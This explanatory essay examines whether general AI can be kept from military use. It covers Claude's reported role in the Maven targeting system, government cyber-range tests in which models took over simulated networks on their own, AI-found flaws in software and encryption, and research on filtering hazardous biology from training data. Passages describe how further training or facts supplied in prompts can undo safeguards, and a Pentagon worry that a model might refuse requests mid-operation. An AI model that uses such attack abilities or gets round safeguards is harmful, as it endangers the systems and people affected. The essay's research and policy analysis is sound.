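# Can General-Purpose AGI Be Kept Apart from Military Use?

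## What it would mean to keep general AI apart from military use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. People disagree about whether such a system could be built and kept apart from military use because they disagree about what causes that use. Some think it follows from the ability itself, while others think it follows from what people decide to do with the ability. The question already arises for general-purpose models, which can each do many tasks they were not separately built for. The same model can summarise medical papers or intercepted messages and help rank possible bombing targets.

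Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, comes close to doing all three. Biologists can use it to summarise and cite the biomedical literature, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences*. US security agencies have their own versions for intelligence analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes these as stronger in the relevant languages and less likely to refuse to work with classified material. The clearest public case of AI being used on intercepted messages involves other firms. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) reported that the Israeli military uses AI to sift intercepted communications, and that its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after October 2023.

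When the US attacked Iran in February 2026, its planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite, surveillance and other intelligence and has Claude embedded in it. The US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped prioritize targets, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. How much of this Claude did is less clear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets. US policy still requires a human to select each target.

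### The terms

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and retrain it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". Others keep custody, meaning they hold the running copy and can monitor it, change it or switch it off.

Dual-use means usable for both civilian and military ends. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and notes that general models fit the existing lists badly. Those lists cover software specifically for developing weapons and leave out software generally available to the public. Governments also disagree about the label. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, applied "dual-use" to general models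 because of what they might help with, including biological weapons, while the EU's AI Act does not use the word for models.

Military use covers three kinds of activity. Weapons use is applying or directing force, intelligence use is collecting and analysing information on others, and support use is everything else a military does, such as logistics and paperwork. Real systems do not always fit just one of these categories. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sorts current applications into intelligence, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. Decision support can involve anything from a staffing plan to a strike plan, so it can fall under either support or weapons use.

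AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls it a moving target because people tend to reserve the name "AI" for whatever computers cannot yet do. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns general-purpose models, whether or not they count as AGI.

### Closer to electricity or to a weapon

The standard comparison comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who described AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) as an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Software that tags images quickly can sort holiday photos, identify products in a shop and process drone video. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) started Project Maven, the predecessor of today's system, to process such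 video.

The comparison with electricity supports both sides. If AI is like electricity, nobody can supply it to civilians in a form useless to armies. But Horowitz argues more broadly that a technology's effects depend much more on how organisations adopt it than on the technology itself. The British invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and thought of it mainly as a base for planes that would spot for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. Much of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to fight with them in combination. On this reading, military potential is widespread, but turning it into military use still takes a good deal of deliberate effort.

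Some AI abilities look closer to weapons than the comparison with electricity suggests. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) recounts how a model for discovering drugs proposed 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours, whereas electricity only powers the laboratory. Cyber operations raise a similar problem. Lonergan expects AI tools to be able to automate breaking into an adversary's systems, evading detection and delivering malware, and an organisation would have little left to build around a model that could do that. The drug example is limited evidence about general AI, because the model was specialised and a list of molecules is a long way from a weapon. The same article says that weaponising AI is still not simple.

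Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, go further and argue that AI's universality and autonomy give it a particularly violent potential. Universality seems a poor reason because, as they grant, the same openness of purpose makes a model useful in medicine. Autonomy is a better reason, because a system that can identify, track and engage an enemy without people has taken over steps that used to need an organisation.

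The electricity comparison has a gap when applied to AGI. Horowitz wrote in 2018 about narrow AI, systems for deliberately limited tasks, and set AGI aside again in 2026. His historical cases depend on how slowly admirals and ministries work out what to do with a new tool. A system as good as skilled people at most intellectual work could help work that out, so institutional slowness would offer less protection than it did with the aircraft carrier.

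### Four things "kept apart" can mean

People who argue about separation are often defending or attacking different things:

- The model lacks military ability.
- No military uses the model, whatever it could do.
- Militaries use the model, but not for weapons.
- Military needs do not steer the model's development, whoever ends up using it.

The claim that AI is inherently dual-use is about what AI can do, and doesn't by itself settle the other items on the list. In *Piercing the Veil*, Viveros Álvarez argues that no clear line can be drawn between civilian and military AI. Part of the argument is that AI is easy to repurpose, but much of the rest is about what companies and the military chose to do. Google, Meta and OpenAI lifted restrictions on military use, and in June 2025 the US military made executives from Meta, OpenAI and other technology firms lieutenant colonels. These decisions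 show how close the companies and the government have become, but they don't establish whether the two could have stayed further apart.

A company can promise to have no military customers even if its software would be useful to an army. In 2018 Horowitz could still describe the AI laboratory DeepMind as actively rejecting work with militaries, and in the same year Google withdrew from Project Maven under pressure from its employees.

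Anthropic was already a willing military supplier when it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over the terms for particular uses of Claude in war. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) proposes an "AI cartel" that would also focus on uses, with the aim of distinguishing military from civilian applications. Any limit on weapons use has to account for the role of intelligence in targeting. The Associated Press found, in a report carried by Fortune, that the Israeli military uses Microsoft's cloud service for intelligence work, transcribing and translating surveillance material, and can then check the results against its own targeting systems, which is a weapons use.

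Steering is the least visible of the four. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models on feedback from government customers, so military and intelligence needs shaped those versions. But an army could make heavy use of a standard commercial model without having influenced how it was built. Technology developed for defense can also end up in civilian use, as GPS did.

### The inevitability argument, link by link

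According to the inevitability argument, someone will put a sufficiently general system to military use, no matter who builds it or why. The argument has five steps, and people dispute each one.

The argument that general AI can't be kept apart from military use starts from the claim that general ability includes military ability. Planning a delivery network and planning a supply line draw on much the same skills, so a system that can do most intellectual work can do much of a staff officer's work. Horowitz, however, thought it plausible in 2018 that the most important military uses would not be dual-use. For instance, the private sector has software for coordinating swarms of drones, but a military swarm has to adapt while the enemy is shooting down some of its drones. A developer might also try to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of a model.

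Next, someone has to turn the ability into working systems. One example in support of the argument is Claude, which within about a year became a tool used daily across most parts of the military, according to The News International's sources. The opposing claim is that integration is the hard part and often fails. Maven's components for fusing data and assessing bomb damage are older than any large language model, as Defense One points out, so Claude was added to a system that already worked. According to Horowitz, bureaucratic resistance led the US military to decline to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. Lonergan likewise questions the assumption that developing a capability means adopting it.

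For general AI to reach military use, states must also be able to get access to it, whether by buying, downloading or stealing it, or by compelling a supplier to provide it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons, the United States would destroy that company. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, replies that AI is more like industrialisation than like a bomb, and that the Pentagon is no better qualified than a company to control it. Gruber (2026) sides with Thompson because he thinks elected leaders, not the heads of defense contractors, should set defense policy. Most of this exchange is about who should have control, but the condition requires only that a determined state can get access. The opposing claim is that a supplier with custody of the weights can decline to sell. Google's withdrawal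 from Maven gives some support to both claims, since Google was able to leave but Palantir took over the work.

The fourth link is that restrictions on use do not hold. Companies have loosened their own restrictions, and when Anthropic refused to, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label that bars federal contracts (Wiblin, 2026). The military kept using Claude while it waited for a replacement. Defenders of restrictions answer that contract terms, refusals trained into a model and custody of the weights can each constrain a user to some degree. The Pentagon's reaction supports them, because a government has little reason to fight a supplier this hard over terms that don't limit what it can do.

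Rivalry between states also pushes AI toward military use. Horowitz argued that nearly every kind of regime has a reason to want military AI, because democracies can put fewer soldiers at risk and autocracies can rely less on people they do not trust. Americans most often cite China's policy of joining civilian and military research as an example of this pressure. Opponents reply that rivals sometimes hold back, as the United States and China did in November 2024 when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

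Military use of general AI is inevitable only if all five links hold. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold 59 per cent of the time if they were independent, but they are not. A government that fears a rival will spend more on integration, press harder for access and tolerate fewer restrictions. Strong rivalry therefore makes the other links more likely to hold together. Anyone trying to keep all militaries away also has to close every route to a capable model, because a state needs only one.

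### What is at stake in a national AGI project

The practical importance of this is clearest in proposals for a government to lead or own the building of AGI. In November 2024, such a project was the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, according to its *2024 Executive Summary*. MeriTalk reports that the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and wanted the Pentagon to help secure priority for it. The commission defined AGI as matching or beating people in every cognitive domain. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts something similar. He expects the leading laboratories to merge under US government leadership and AGI to become the country's most important national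 defense project.

Putting a civilian agency in charge might keep the benefits of a national project without the weapons, depending on what causes the drift toward military use. If the cause is defense leadership, a civilian agency would prevent it. If the cause is what the system can do, the agency would end up with a system that the military wants just as much, inside the same government.

Even people who think purpose matters have reason to doubt that a civilian charter would be enough. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would be more closely integrated with the US government than several competing ones. It could be designed with checks and balances, but these would be policies, and so easier to reverse than the checks that come from competition. A civilian mandate would be one such policy. However, Forethought's work on Intelsat,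 the international project behind the first global communications satellite network, predicts that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes and gives this as a reason not to model a project on the Manhattan Project. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* lists less competitive pressure to develop dangerous military applications as a possible effect of project design. If that is right, a project's design can weaken the rivalry that drives the chain.

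The two hypotheses predict different things:

| Where to look | If capability drives the drift | If purpose and leadership drive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model with no military sponsor | Military users arrive soon after the ability does | Military users arrive only if someone in charge lets them in |
| A supplier that refuses | The state replaces or compels the supplier, and the use continues | The use stops or stays narrow |
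| Similar models under different rules | Military uses converge | Differences last |
| The timing of new military uses | They follow gains in the models | They follow changes in policy, contracts or leadership |
| A ban on a purpose, where the ability remains | States break it once the military gain is large | States can keep to it for a long time |

Both hypotheses predict heavy military use of a system that the Pentagon builds, so evidence from defense-led programs cannot decide between them. Claude's case does not settle the question either. Anthropic, a commercial company, built Claude for general sale, and it still ended up in a targeting system, as the capability hypothesis predicts. But it got there because Anthropic chose to sell to the military and to build versions for security agencies. Timing does not help much in the American case, because the models improved during the same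 years that companies dropped their restrictions. Better tests would compare systems with the same abilities but different purposes or rules.

Each hypothesis could also be right about a different kind of use. Capability might lead to intelligence and support uses almost everywhere, while purpose and rules still determine whether a model helps to direct force. In that case, a civilian agency would not keep AGI away from the military, but it could still affect whether AGI is used in weapons.

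## Whether military ability can be left out of a general model

The inevitability argument starts from the claim that a system trained for general work develops military abilities without anyone asking for them. Computer security is the best area for testing this claim, because hacking is useful in espionage and war, and government testers have measured how well models built for general sale can do it.

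### Repairing software and breaking into it

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. To repair such a flaw, a programmer first has to find it by reading the code, working out what its writers assumed about the data it would receive, looking for an input that breaks the assumption, and running the program to see what happens. An attacker goes through the same steps. The work differs only at the end, when the programmer rewrites the faulty lines and the attacker writes code to exploit them. Even then it overlaps, because a programmer with hundreds of bugs to fix needs to know which ones an attacker could use, and the surest way to find out is to try exploiting them.

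Some of an attacker's work, such as staying unnoticed on a monitored network, has less to do with programming. But if programming and attacking software share most of their steps, a developer who trains a model to program well should expect it to be good at finding ways into software too.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux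 kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws, and developed many of the attacks, without human steering.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find the flaws first. In October 2026 the company moved the program's members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access. Security professionals who qualify can now use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer of the automatic blocks that stop other customers.

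Anthropic attributes Mythos's strength in security directly to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and its announcement reports no experiment that isolates the cause. Mythos may also have learned a good deal from the large public literature on security. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with text about hacking and once without, and compare the two.

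Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays one of their points, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to the suggestion that Mythos was unique, but it strengthens the case for transfer. Two companies, each training a general model, reached similar hacking ability by the same spring, as one would expect if the ability comes with general skill.

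### What government testers measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model starts with an initial point of access and must gain control of the whole network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version did better a month later and also solved a range no model had solved before.

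AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

| Test published | Model | Range | Runs solved |
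| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

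GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article also lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching the simulated network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Switching off the safeguards matters a lot for what a member of the public could do with the model, but much less here, because safeguards govern whether a model will use an ability it already has. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because avoiding detection is one of the skills that ordinary programming teaches least.

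Models' cyber abilities have also grown faster than projected. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. In September OpenAI put Astra at its "critical" threshold for cyber risk and at first limited the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

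Holding a model back delays the spread of its abilities for a limited time. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluations of cyber ability, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the closed models' more recent jumps.

### The cryptography findings

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the key. Anyone who finds a shortcut can, in principle, read the messages. Governments therefore employ mathematicians to look for shortcuts. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency in the United States. By 2026, general models had become very good at mathematics and began to produce results in the NSA's field.

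The early results were public and did little immediate harm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

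On November 30 Anthropic released four more papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures underlying much of the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack a family of problems on which new US standards rest. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a panel of cryptographers, finds that using the new attack against the current standards takes vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. In theory, though, if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.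 The panel expects others to improve the attack soon.

The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. So one model, doing one kind of mathematics, produced results useful both to code-breakers and to the people whose messages they are trying to read, much as skill with code is useful to both attackers and programmers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the work, said it remained confident in its new standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

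A separate set of findings is still secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA and two other US bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods.

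By then the NSA had intervened. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the government asked them to pause. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the agency's request. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who say that Google stopped too, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had. The Reuters sources also say that the NSA is considering security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a right to see significant findings first.

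This is probably the best evidence for the first link. Commercial companies trained models to be good at mathematics in general, and the models helped to produce results that the national code-breaking agency wanted to control. The ability came "unasked" in the sense that it had no military sponsor, but people chose to apply it to encryption. The joint statement says the companies deliberately test their models' cryptographic abilities, to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. Google reportedly almost halted its work in the field in November, which shows that a company can decide to stop this research, though it can't easily make its model worse at it. The companies are instead adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

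### Filtering the training data

To keep a model from having an ability, a developer can try removing the material that teaches it from the training data. Developers usually train a finished model to suppress what it knows instead, but people with the weights can undo that with several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned something would be harder to tamper with.

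The researchers chose biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so that they could safely test models' knowledge of it with multiple-choice questions. A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a simple program flagged any training document that contained two or more of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full set, and compared them.

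The filtered models showed little knowledge of the target subject and no observed loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach the missing material back, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Filtering did more than ten times better on this test than methods applied to a finished model.

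The models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and the team stopped training once the models could reach 50 per cent on a test where guessing gets 25. There was less knowledge to keep out than in a leading model. A government could also retrain a model on far more data than the 300 million tokens used here, which are about a twentieth of one per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training. And the "unrelated" abilities do not include closely related ones. The test covers parts of virology that medical researchers also need, so a model that fails it would presumably be less useful to some of them.

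A larger weakness was that the filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers included them in a question, as a search tool might. It helped to add a method that disrupts how a finished model handles harmful material, but no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

### From knowledge to a result in the laboratory

Even a model that has the knowledge may not pass on much ability to its user. O'Brien and colleagues recount that by 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific background make biological or chemical weapons. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference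 to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The result shows that someone can have a good answer and still be far from a working experiment. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the judgment to notice when something has gone wrong, and both are slow to learn from written advice. However, a trial of this size could have missed a moderate benefit, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

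That gap protects much less against a state than against a novice. A government weapons laboratory already employs people with the practical skill and judgment, and the trial did not measure what a model would add to their work. In computer security the gap nearly disappears for everyone, because the model can carry out the work itself. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over its simulated network without human help.

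### Missing facts that a model can work out

The evidence suggests that rare facts are easier to leave out of a model than general skill. If an ability depends on rare facts, a developer can remove part of it by removing a limited set of documents from the training data. No such set exists for the ability to find software flaws, which depends on general programming skill. To keep that ability out, a developer would have to remove much of what taught the model to program, and the model would then program badly.

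Stronger models make this distinction less secure, because they can work out facts that were not in their training data. Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg that the software's developers did not know about, so no filter could have removed descriptions of them from the training data. The same is true of an unpublished weakness in an encryption scheme. The model finds such facts by reasoning and can often check them by running a program or verifying a proof.

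Biology is different because reasoning alone often can't settle what is true. A model may propose that a change to an organism will have some effect, but somebody usually has to do the experiment. For instance, somebody would still have had to make and test the biochemical weapons that the drug-discovery model proposed. Filtering is therefore likely to remain of some use where a missing fact can only come from a laboratory and the user doesn't have one. It is hard to tell how much use from *Deep Ignorance*, because its models were too small to do this kind of reasoning. Measuring how much of the missing knowledge a model can recover by reasoning would require a leading model trained on filtered data and given plenty of time to think.

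Filtering has a more basic limit when it comes to military use. It works best on knowledge about biological weapons, which nearly all states have renounced by treaty. Armies and intelligence agencies mostly want a general model for programming, translation, analysis and planning, the same skills that civilian customers pay for. A developer could drop military manuals from the training data, but an army can supply its own manuals with each question. The models in O'Brien's experiment could use facts supplied in this way.

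Some military abilities don't seem to come from general training. Horowitz gives the example of controlling a drone swarm under fire, and recognising a particular submarine from its sound is probably another. Both depend on data that armed forces collect and rarely publish, so a commercial developer has little of it to filter out. A military that wants those abilities has to supply its own data and do a lot of engineering.

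## What turns a general model into a military system

A newly trained model has no access to an army's data and isn't installed on the army's secure networks. Turning it into a military system takes seven steps, and the company that trained it does little in most of them.

| Step | Who decides | What the model's developer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military data | The forces and agencies that hold it | Nothing |
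| Secure networks | Government security officials | Agree to supply the model and pass vetting |
| Linking software | The military and its contractor | Nothing, once the contractor has the model |
| Tuning | The military or its contractor, for most methods | Often nothing, unless the customer wants a special version |
| Testing | The military and its cloud providers | Respond to feedback |
| Trained users | Commanders | Nothing |
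| Authority to act | Commanders, under government policy | Nothing, though its contract may forbid some uses |

This is how it works when the Pentagon buys a model, as it did with Claude. An open-weight model could become a military system without its developer doing anything.

### Installing and adapting the model

Armed forces hold most of the data that a military system needs, but it is scattered. The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Many sensors store data in custom formats that are hard to combine. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data before such software existed.

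Mistakes in the data carry over into whatever system uses it. On February 28, 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Defense One reports that the building had once been part of the military base next door, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it is unclear whether AI played a part, and that officials blamed human error rather than new technology. A better language model would have helped only if it had newer data to check the target against.

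The Pentagon usually needs the developer's cooperation to get a model onto a classified network. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in the company's suit over the "supply chain risk" label. The government also needs enough computers that meet its security rules. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called this one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

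A language model mostly takes in and produces text. Other software has to fetch the relevant data, add it to the model's instructions, and pass the answer to a map or a database. In Maven, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform does this. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks through that platform.

Someone then has to fit the model to the task. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes how a programmer could do this with Microsoft's commercial cloud service. The programmer can write careful instructions with a few examples, or add a search program that finds relevant passages in the military's own documents and adds them to each question. The programmer can also train the model further on examples of the task, which takes only a few commands. None of this requires the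 developer's staff, although further training requires either the model's weights or a supplier who offers it as a service.

Developers sometimes do this work anyway, as Anthropic did for its Claude Gov models. When the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

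The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Once the model is running, the company can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The developer's consent therefore matters most before delivery. Afterwards, the company can still withhold new versions and object to how the military uses the one it delivered.

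### What the language model adds to Maven

Maven could find targets before it had Claude. Computer-vision programs trained to recognise particular kinds of objects mark possible targets in drone and satellite images with a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. According to CSIS, a user can then choose a target, compare available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving data between them.

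In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. Little of that gain can have come from Claude, because Palantir brought it onto classified networks only at the end of that period.

The language model lets analysts make requests in ordinary words. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official at the agency estimated that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS takes both accounts from a book by Katrina Manson. Maven also uses language models for the more routine task of helping staff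 work out what intelligence they may share with allies.

Johansson and Riihonen thought similar tasks were feasible in 2025. They questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses of language models, assessed its answers, and tried it on some of the tasks. It summarised well, condensing thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. They were much more doubtful about real-time uses such as monitoring network traffic, because of delays and because a unit might lack the connection a cloud service needs. Copilot also gave different answers on different days and cited sources that did not support its claims.

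Some of this is out of date because the tests used GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in October 2023, and later models are far more capable. But a unit in the field still needs a connection to the model or a computer to run it on. Mazol said the Pentagon wants to put computing in containers near the troops, which would address that problem.

### What people still do

Planning a strike involves many people. In an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, reported by Defense One, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for individual units. Maven can shorten several of these steps, but people have to approve the result.

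Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and did not connect it to weapons (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

The rest of the system can be much closer to the weapon. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once a person approves a target, Palantir's software can pass it automatically to the weapon. In one example from a company representative, the software sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defense business, said the military decides how far to automate, within the law. Neither Palantir nor the company that trained the language model makes that decision.

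### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Anthropic would not discuss specific operations, and the Pentagon declined to comment. A senior official then said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters.

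Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later told the story on the record. Fortune (2026) quotes his worry that the software might refuse a request during "the next fight like this one" and put troops at risk. The court's order appears to cover the same incident. Neither side disputed in court that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its tools being used in that situation. So the evidence that the military used Claude in the raid is fairly strong, but none of these accounts describes what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping find Maduro.

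Officials have confirmed a good deal about the use of Maven against Iran and much less about the use of Claude. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools were cutting some work from hours or days to seconds. He also said that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Cooper did not name the tools. In September, Stanley said Maven had helped the US strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

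The claims about Claude rest mainly on unnamed sources. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reports that the Washington Post had three such sources for its account of Maven's role. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. In the first week of the war, Reuters reported in *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) that it could not immediately determine whether Maven had played a part in either Venezuela or Iran.

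Accounts of Claude's role in targeting also differ. Defense One describes it as only an interface, but Klare writes that with Claude added, commanders can generate target lists by type, rank them by importance, and get new lists after the system reviews damage reports. Both accounts could be true if Claude turns a commander's request into a search and other programs supply and score the targets, though Claude would still be helping to produce a ranked target list, which goes beyond administrative work.

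### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

Integrating a general model into military systems can be slow. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an unnamed US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform for unclassified work. The official, who pays for Claude at home, said 20 minutes with it there was enough to do work that would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil lacked an API, the connection through which other programs can send requests to a model, and the official couldn't build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox.

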